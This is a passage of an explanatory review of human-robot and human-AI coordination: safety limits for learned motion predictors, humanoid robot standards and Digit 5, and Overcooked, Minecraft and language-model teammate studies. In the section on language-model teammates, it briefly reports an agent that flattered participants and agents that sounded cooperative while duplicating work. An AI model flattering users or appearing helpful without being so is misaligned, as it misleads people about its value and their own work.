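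When a prediction shortens the required distance, an error in it can injure someone, so the prediction becomes part of the safety function and has to meet the same performance level as the sensors and brakes. Suppose the robot relies on one prediction a minute, and one in 100,000 is dangerously wrong. That is 0.0006 dangerous errors an hour, 600 times the limit for performance level d. In Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026), Daniele Pucci, whose company makes humanoid robots, likewise distinguishes a machine that is clever on average from one that is safe in the worst case.

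It would also be hard to prove that a predictor is good enough. Engineers can estimate how often a relay or a brake fails from data on its parts, and add a second one in case the first breaks. But a learned predictor can be dangerously wrong even when nothing has broken. Testing alone would require about 3 million hours without a dangerous error to show, with 95% confidence, that such errors occur less than once in a million hours. The conformal margins described for pedestrians would require at least 999,999 recorded reaches for a miss rate of one in a million.

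Some research tries to make prediction failures safer. Confidence-aware prediction, for instance, widens the robot's forecast when the person's movements stop fitting the model. Standards bodies are also working on how to certify learned components. *Built for the Real World*, by the humanoid robot maker Agility Robotics, describes the company's contribution to ISO/IEC TS 22440, which concerns AI in safety functions. The company wants developers to measure how often and why models fail, detect failures as they happen, and keep monitoring installed systems for conditions nobody anticipated.

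Agility wants to use a learned model for the safety function of detecting people. Detection is easier to test than prediction because a recording shows where a person was, whereas a worker's next movement, like a pedestrian's, may depend on what the robot does. Until someone solves this testing problem, a cautious designer will use predictions to choose the robot's path and leave the 1.6 metres per second in the formula unchanged.

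### Feeling safe and being safe

A worker can be safe beside a robot arm and still feel threatened by it or, more dangerously, feel safe when they are not. Research on perceived safety suggests that people respond strongly to how predictable the arm is. Beschi, Faroni and colleagues (2020), in *How motion planning affects human factors in human-robot collaboration*, cite a virtual-reality study by Koppenborg and colleagues in which faster and less predictable robots made people feel more at risk, more anxious and more burdened by the work. Performance also tended to be worse. *Cobot Motion Planning Algorithm for Ensuring Human Safety Based on Behavioral Dynamics* cites similar findings on mental workload. A worker who doesn't trust the robot spends effort checking that it is doing the right thing.

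Beschi and colleagues ran experiments with 32 people, 24 of whom had worked with robots for more than six months. In one experiment, participants unscrewed screws while a robot arm moved parts nearby. In a few of the twelve cycles, the arm changed either its path or its speed and acceleration. About 38% of participants said the robot hindered them when it changed its path, while 19% said so when it changed its speed and acceleration. None of the 24 experienced participants found its movements dangerous.

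In the other experiment, participants carried screws to the arm, so they had to coordinate with it. Most noticed when the total time of each movement changed, but roughly three-quarters didn't notice a change in the arm's speed and acceleration that left the total time the same. Beschi and colleagues recommend planners that produce repeatable paths with predictable durations. They advise against basic planners that search at random, like the one used for the functional motion in the tea experiment, because these may find a different path each time.

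Human-aware planning changes the arm's path on purpose. In Lasota and Shah's experiment, the robot changed its path to suit the worker's next task, whereas the changes in Beschi and colleagues' experiment were random and served no purpose that participants could see. This difference may explain the apparent conflict between the two, since a worker may accept a new path that makes room for them. People in the tea experiment likewise came to regard the motion they found easiest to work with as the most predictable.

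A robot can also signal its planned path to workers in advance. Grushko, Vysocký and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Mutual Understanding for Human-Robot Collaboration*, note that workers can become anxious when an arm changes its path and comes towards them, because they don't know where it is going. Their system combines human-aware planning with a wearable device that conveys the planned path through touch.

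People may take more risks around a robot that feels safe. Hayne and colleagues observed that as people got used to a robot, they moved faster and used the free space around it. This makes the team quicker but leaves less room if the arm does something unusual. Beschi and colleagues warn that workers, especially experienced ones, overestimate their distance from the robot. Their evidence for this is weak. In the unscrewing task, the gripper came within about 40 cm of people, and more than four in five participants said the robot had not been far away.

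None of these experiments measured injuries. Greater separation and better ratings are encouraging, but a safety engineer would also want to know the injury rate per million hours worked beside unfenced robot arms, and whether it changes as workers become more confident. Accident counts alone would not answer this, because the total can rise as more robots are installed even if each one becomes safer.

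### Robots that fall when they stop

Cutting power is the usual response to danger, but it creates a new danger with a humanoid because the robot falls over, whereas a bench arm's brakes lock and hold it in position. A 70 kg humanoid with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor can release about 620 joules if it collapses, compared with the 5 joules of kinetic energy in an arm with a moving mass of 10 kg at 1 metre per second.

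An early version of Agility's two-legged warehouse robot, Digit, had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added an external safety controller, but the robot fell if communication with it failed. Later versions carry their own safety controller, a separate industrial computer that steps in if the main software makes a bad decision. They also have a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered until the robot has slowed to a halt, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. The controller's safety functions meet performance level d, but Agility still kept these robots behind barriers.

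The existing standards did not cover factory robots that move around and have to balance. According to the proposal to ISO for a new standard, ISO 10218 doesn't deal with the risks of robots that move around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that have to balance, and the standard for service robots doesn't apply in factories. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is for industrial robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning that they need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It doesn't cover robots in homes or public places. In mid-2026 it was a committee draft, and ISO had opened a consultation on it. A second part will deal with how companies install and use these robots.

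Humanoid robots are arriving before the standard. Counterpoint Research forecast that manufacturers would ship more than 50,000 of them in 2026, according to Robotics & Automation News. Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* and found that most concerned physical safety, with much less on standards or on social and ethical questions such as users' trust.

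China has acted sooner on national standards. Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) reports that the country's first six standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027. They recommend a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people, about half the pace of a stroll. A lower speed shortens the robot's stopping distance, as in the table, but doesn't prevent a fall.

In September 2026 Agility unveiled Digit 5, a humanoid robot designed to work near people without barriers. According to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), it uses AI and new sensors to recognise when people are close, stops or sits down if necessary to avoid a collision, and gives visible and audible signals before it moves. Tangermann's *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees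 when someone comes round a corner. Kneeling leaves the robot less far to fall, though the movement looks like fear.

Sitting down also takes time. If the robot needed 0.1 seconds to react and 2 seconds to sit, someone approaching at 1.6 metres per second would cover 3.4 metres before it finished. The robot would have to detect them from at least that far away, or do something quicker first, such as standing still. In a warehouse with blind corners, it may not see people that early. According to Claims Journal, legged humanoids are still less predictable and riskier near people than similar robots on wheels.

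Agility calls its aim "cooperative safety". Before Digit 5 existed, Melonie Wise of Agility told Tech Briefs that this means a person and a robot can share a space but not handle the same things. In collaborative safety, they can hold the same object at once. Digit 5 is therefore not meant to carry a table with Ana, even if it could accurately predict which way she would turn it.

Agility's robots have operated for more than 65,000 hours in customers' facilities. That is a long record for a humanoid, but it is about 2% of the 3 million hours in the earlier calculation, and the earlier robots worked behind barriers. The record therefore provides little evidence of how often a robot without barriers would hurt someone.

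Generative Bionics covers its Gene.01 robot with a skin that detects force, contact and nearby objects, and plans to test the robot in a working Italian shipyard in early 2027. A skin can detect a touch that a camera misses, but it gives the robot little warning of a person walking towards it.

Tangermann quotes Agility's technology chief, Pras Velagapudi, as saying that Digit 5's response depends on what sort of human presence it detects. That describes a reaction to where people are and perhaps how they are moving, not the kind of goal inference that the joystick and kitchen robots used. In describing its safety system, Agility mentions detecting people but not estimating what they want. A model of intentions could still make such a robot more useful. If Digit 5 could tell that a worker was heading for the next aisle, it could step aside early and keep working, and sit down only if the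 worker came towards it after all.

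## Coordinating with an AI partner in Overcooked and Minecraft

A program controlling a video game character can't injure its partner, and it can practise for billions of moves before it plays with a person. Cooking and building games therefore let researchers study coordination on a much larger scale than they could with one robot arm in a laboratory. Researchers can also use these games to test whether an AI partner needs a model of the person or can learn to cooperate by practising with other programs.

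### Good with copies, poor with people

For *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll, Shah and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it, which earns the team 20 points. At each step a cook can move one square, stand still, or use whatever is in front of it. Both cooks see the whole kitchen and know the recipe, so they only have to divide the work and keep out of each other's way.

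The cooks learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and increasingly chooses those that earn more points. In self-play, a program trains with a copy of itself. Self-play had already produced programs that could compete with human experts at Go and other competitive games, where an opponent's mistake only helps. In the paper's competitive example, a program's predicted score is 3 points, but it gets 7 because the human plays badly. In the cooperative example, the program makes a move worth 8 points if the human replies with the best move, but the human makes a different one and both get 1.

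Copies can also learn to rely on conventions that nobody else shares. Two copies trained in Ana and Ben's hallway might both learn to always step right. This would always work in training, but a person who stepped left would block them. Carroll and colleagues noticed something similar in Coordination Ring, a kitchen where cooks walk around a central counter. For each part of the task, self-play cooks usually expected everyone to go around in one particular direction, and they kept colliding with a human partner until the human gave way. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play cooks used only one and waited for the human to serve soup from it while the human was busy filling the other.

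To train a better partner, Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens. They used these games to train a network to predict what a person would do next, a method called behaviour cloning, and then trained a new cook with this network as its partner. In a study with 60 people, the new cook scored significantly higher than cooks trained with copies of themselves (self-play, p = .01) and cooks from a population that had trained together (p < .01). It did better than the best alternative in three kitchens and about as well in the other two.

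The advantage was smaller than in simulation, perhaps because real people worked out the self-play cooks' habits and adjusted to them. An incorrect model of the person can also do harm. A planning program that used one imitation human as its model of the partner got stuck in loops when tested with a different one.

### Practising with many partners

*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) introduces Fictitious Co-Play, a training method that avoids the slow and expensive work of recording people. It first trains 32 cooks in self-play from different random starting points, so that they can settle on different conventions, and keeps an untrained, a half-trained and a fully trained version of each. A new cook then learns to score well with all 96. Those partners no longer learn, so the new cook has to do all the adapting.

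Practising with the less skilled partners was essential. When the new cook practised only with fully trained ones, the number of soups it delivered per game fell from 10.6 to 4.7 with an imitation human, and from 8.6 to 1.0 with a partner that acted at random. In a study with 114 people, each of whom played with every type of cook, the cook trained with Fictitious Co-Play scored significantly higher than those trained through self-play or with an imitation human. People also preferred it as a partner.

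Practice partners trained from random starting points may not differ in the ways people do. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes CoMeDi, an agent trained with partners that follow deliberately different conventions. When 25 people played Coordination Ring with four agents, only CoMeDi beat the average score that people achieved with an expert human partner (p = .045).

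The partners in Fictitious Co-Play are also all trained to maximize the score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and collects only tomatoes. A Fictitious Co-Play cook still adds onions, which makes the soup worthless. The paper proposes adding partners with such preferences to the training pool, even when the preferences lower the score. The designer then doesn't need recordings of people, but does need some idea of what people might want.

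### Avoiding arbitrary choices

Researchers can also try to build a program that doesn't depend on conventions. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate this with a game for two strangers. Each pulls one of ten levers, and they score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Two copies of a program trained in self-play settle on one of the nine and score 1 point every time. Strangers have no way to agree on one of the nine, so if both choose among them at random, they match one time in nine and average 0.11 points. They do much better with the tenth lever, because it is the only one that both can single out.

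Other-Play finds this answer by changing the labels on one player's side during training. It looks for

the policy π that maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all φ

Here π₁ and π₂ are the two players' halves of the policy, J is their score, and φ is a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping levers 4 and 7. A policy that relies on lever 4 fails whenever the partner's labels differ, but pulling the 0.9 lever works under every relabelling.

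Other-Play helps in the card game Hanabi, in which players can't see their own cards and depend on each other's hints. Programs trained by self-play develop codes for these hints. Carroll and colleagues mention programs that used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, which no human would immediately understand. When separately trained programs were paired, those trained with Other-Play scored higher than those trained by self-play. In preliminary tests, they also scored higher with people.

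Other-Play needs a list of the game's symmetries, the relabellings that leave the game unchanged. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) point out in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* that these are computationally hard to find. They instead train a series of players, each learning to respond to the one below it, and get competitive results without such a list. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes agents that learn the symmetries for themselves. In one Overcooked kitchen, this raised the average score of separately trained agents from 6.74 to 15.8.

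Other-Play also deliberately ignores labels, even though people find them useful. In the hallway, an Other-Play robot would treat left and right as interchangeable, while a person would follow the local custom of keeping right. Hu and colleagues designed the method for partners who also use it, which people don't do.

### Practising in many kitchens

Each of the cooks described so far practised in the kitchen where it would later work. Carroll and colleagues had suggested that a program trained on many layouts might have to learn more general habits, closer to those of people. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea. Its simulator can generate about 10¹⁷ different kitchens and runs up to 10 million steps a minute on one graphics processor. A cook trained in self-play for 3 billion steps, in a randomly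 chosen kitchen each time, without ever seeing the five standard kitchens.

They first tried the method in a simpler game, where two players score by moving to different green squares. Pairs trained by self-play learned a fixed rule, such as red goes up and blue goes down, which failed with players who had learned the opposite. Players trained with Fictitious Co-Play adapted to their partner but failed when the squares moved. Players trained on many arrangements of the squares coped with both new partners and moved squares. Similarly, cooks trained with Fictitious Co-Play in a single *Overcooked* kitchen scored nothing in 100 new kitchens.

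Eighty people then played with the different cooks, half in Coordination Ring and half in a kitchen called Counter Circuit. The cook trained on many kitchens scored significantly higher than Fictitious Co-Play (p < .001), even though Fictitious Co-Play had trained in the test kitchen. The many-kitchen cook scored lower than E3T, which also trains in the test kitchen. E3T trains with a partner that sometimes acts at random, and it learns to predict what its partner will do.

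People nevertheless rated the cook trained on many kitchens above E3T, the higher scorer. They found it the most adaptive and least frustrating partner, and it collided with them least often. Jha and colleagues think the cook's habit of getting out of the way may lower the score, especially when the person is following a poor plan. Some of the joystick users described earlier also preferred a slower system that left them more in control, so performance scores alone don't show which partner people will prefer.

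### How much coordination the kitchens require

These results show that practice can replace recordings of people in training, but they may not show that the cooks have learned to coordinate. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) argue in *OvercookedV2* that cooks trained by self-play fail with strangers mostly because a stranger leads them into situations they have never seen, such as plates left on several counters.

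To test this, they trained ten cooks separately in self-play. They then trained ten more, also in self-play, but started each game from a situation that had come up when two different cooks were paired. This gave the second ten experience of unfamiliar situations without letting them agree on conventions. The table shows the average scores.

| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play, with a copy | Ordinary self-play, with a stranger | Varied starts, with a copy | Varied starts, with a stranger |
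|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Two of the kitchens had hardly any gap. Varied starts nearly closed the gap in Forced Coordination and more than halved it in Counter Circuit. The largest remaining gap, 71 points, was in Coordination Ring, where cooks have to agree on a direction, so conventions may still matter there. Carroll and colleagues had thought it unlikely that their imitation human helped only by creating more varied situations, but the new result makes this more plausible. The benefit of varied situations may also explain why Fictitious Co-Play needed its clumsy partners.

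Gessler and colleagues therefore designed new kitchens in which neither cook can see everything and only one knows the recipe. In Grounded Coordination, the informed cook can press a button to show the other the recipe, for a small penalty. In Test-Time Protocol, the cooks find out whether a dish was right only when they deliver it, so they have to work out a signal as they go. In Demo Cook, the informed cook shows the recipe by putting the right ingredient in the pot. Wrong dishes lose points, so scores can be negative. This table gives the results for the simpler version of each kitchen.

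| Kitchen | Self-play, with a copy | Self-play, with a stranger | Varied starts, with a stranger | Other-Play, with a stranger | Fictitious Co-Play, with a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination | 154 | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| Test-Time Protocol | 145 | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| Demo Cook | 172 | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |

Cooks trained through self-play used private codes, such as leaving a certain ingredient on the middle counter, which partners they hadn't trained with misread. Varied starts helped a good deal in Demo Cook, but experience of unusual situations wasn't enough, and no method came close to the scores that copies of the same cook achieved together. No people took part, so the scores don't show how well a person would do as the partner. A person who saw an onion go into the pot would probably understand the hint. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot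 Coordination* (2026) uses Demo Cook to study whether a cook picks up such hints better if it is also told what a visible partner is attending to.

### Working out which house a person is building

Even in the new kitchens, both cooks want to serve the dish on the order, whereas in the assistance games described earlier, only the person knows the goal. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) makes such a game out of *Minecraft*, in which players build with blocks. The person sees a blueprint of a house, but the assistant sees only what the two of them have built so far. The space is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks and there are ten types of block, counting air, which allows for more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. That is too many for a program to go through one by one, as the joystick robot did with its short list of objects.

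The team gains a point for each correct block and loses one for each wrong block. An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement-learning method learned to do almost nothing, because most of its blocks early in training were wrong and it lost fewer points by not building.

AssistanceZero separates predicting the person's goal from choosing an action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go, and uses a neural network to predict four things: which actions look promising, how many points the team can still earn, which type of block belongs in each place, and what the person will do next. A search program then simulates sequences of actions. It picks an action for the assistant, samples a likely response by the person, and adds up the expected points. The network learns from the results, which improves the next round of searches.

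Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.8 that a place needs stone. Putting stone there gains 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points on average. With a probability of 0.3, it would lose an average of 0.4 points, so the assistant should do something else until it has more information. It can dig the foundation, which requires little information about the house. The kitchen robot followed the same logic when it fetched ingredients common to several recipes.

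The assistant has to practise with a simulated person. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated people, three of which are shown in the table. Prediction error measures how badly each one predicted the actions of real people building alone, so lower is better.

| Simulated person | Prediction error | House finished after 5 minutes | House finished after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks reward, with some randomness | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
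| Imitates recordings of people | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| Imitates people and plans ahead | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

The reward-seeking model approximates the noisily rational model that many of the robots in earlier sections relied on. It built the house far too fast and predicted people poorly. Imitation alone predicted individual actions best, but its small errors added up and it built too slowly. Combining imitation with planning gave a realistic pace and nearly the same accuracy, using only 18 recorded games by five people. Assistants that had trained with purely reward-seeking models did worst when they worked with other simulated people. The noisily rational model may be good enough for predicting someone walking to one of two doors, but building a house leaves much more room for habits that the reward doesn't capture.

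In Laidlaw and colleagues' simulations, the best assistant reduced the person's building actions from 245 to 179 and placed about a quarter of the house itself. An assistant that learned by imitation, roughly as a chatbot does in the first stages of its training, reduced the person's actions by only four.

Sixteen people then built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with each of the two assistants, and with an expert human player, in varying order. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone (p < .05). On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated its helpfulness at 3.1, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They were especially impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the person removed one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

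The study is small, and its main measure counts actions rather than time or attention. The blueprint also fixed the goal in advance, so nobody changed their mind halfway through, as a cook might. Still, the results help to clarify when an AI partner needs an explicit model of the person. Varied practice can be enough, without any human data, if everyone knows the goal and it stays the same, as in the original *Overcooked*. When only the person knows the goal, the assistant has to interpret their actions, and it does this better with a more realistic model of them.

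### Teaming with language models

Language models are trained on a great deal of human writing, so they may have learned many human conventions that Overcooked agents trained by self-play never encounter. Results from Mangalindan and colleagues fit this idea. Their language-model planner often failed when paired with a copy of itself but succeeded with all five human partners. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) uses versions of Hanabi to test how well language-model agents coordinate with one another without agreed conventions.

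In *Evaluating Generative Models as Interactive Emergent Representations of Human-Like Collaborative Behavior*, Shaji, Hassan and colleagues (2026) had 27 people play a game with a language-model agent. The partners had to change the colours of four boxes to match four others. One partner had an axe and the other a pickaxe, and some colours required a particular tool, so they had to share the work. They could talk by text.

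Participants mostly gave the agent high ratings. They liked that it said what it was planning, took the initiative and kept track of what was left to do. Some complained that it was slow, praised them too much or worked as if it were alone. The study didn't compare the agent with another partner, so the ratings show that people enjoyed the game but not that the agent made them more effective.

Shaji and colleagues also had pairs of agents play together, and used other language models to label the moments when an agent considered its partner's view, planned around the partner or asked for clarification. Agents based on the model Qwen3-Coder asked for clarification and planned around their partners most often, but only 50% of them finished the task in time. Agents based on MiniMax-M2 showed much less of this behaviour and often duplicated their partners' work, but 96% finished. An agent can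 therefore sound like a good teammate when it isn't, at least in a task that rewards persistence. The labels are only moderately reliable, since they agreed imperfectly with those of a single human annotator.

*Collaborative Search Meets Large Language Models* (2026), a controlled comparison, also found that making teamwork feel easier did not necessarily improve the result. In the study, 40 pairs of people researched and wrote reports with four tools: two language-model agents, a conversational search tool and Google Search. The agents made the work feel less demanding and improved teamwork. The agent that answered questions directly helped partners most in keeping track of each other's work and sharing information. But reports assembled from text copied from web pages were better than those based on answers copied from the agents, because the pages offered more material to choose from.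 Waiting for the agents and clarifying requests also used up some of the time they saved, and people worried about whether the direct answers were complete and trustworthy.

Results from a single session may also be misleading. In *Out of sync* (2026), 17 teams of students solved problems with a language-model teammate called Alex Ivy once a week for five weeks. Some teams had a supportive version, and others had one that challenged their thinking. Teams with the supportive version at first rated their collaboration lower than the other teams did, but by the end they rated it higher. These ratings don't show which teams solved the problems better, though.

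### What carries over from robots

Goal inference carries over best from these games to robots. In *Minecraft*, AssistanceZero reduced the work people had to do, while in *Overcooked*, a cook that ignored its partner's preference for tomatoes spoiled the soup. The *Minecraft* study doesn't isolate the benefit of inferring the goal, because AssistanceZero also planned ahead and the assistant trained by imitation did not.

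People's preference for the cook that gave way over one that scored more is also good evidence that they value a partner who adapts. The accommodating cook changed its moves in response to theirs but, unlike the robot with the table, had no explicit estimate of how adaptable they were. Whether such an estimate would help in *Overcooked* is an open question.

Showing intentions matters too, but software can do it without legible motion. A cook that moves one square at a time can't curve its path slightly to signal its goal, as a robot arm can, but it can reveal something about that goal by which ingredient it picks up, as in Demo Cook. A program can also display its plan. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) describes a version of *Overcooked* in which arrows on the screen show where the AI cook will probably go next. The language-model agents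 used words, and participants said they liked this, but nobody compared them with agents that didn't share their plans.

These games have no equivalent of stopping distances. If two cooks try to enter the same square in *Overcooked*, neither moves and both lose a step, and in *Minecraft* a player can remove a wrong block with one action. An assistant in these games can therefore act on a guess that is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. An agent that can delete a colleague's files shouldn't act on such weak guesses. Like the factory arm, it needs limits that hold even when it wrongly predicts what the person wants.
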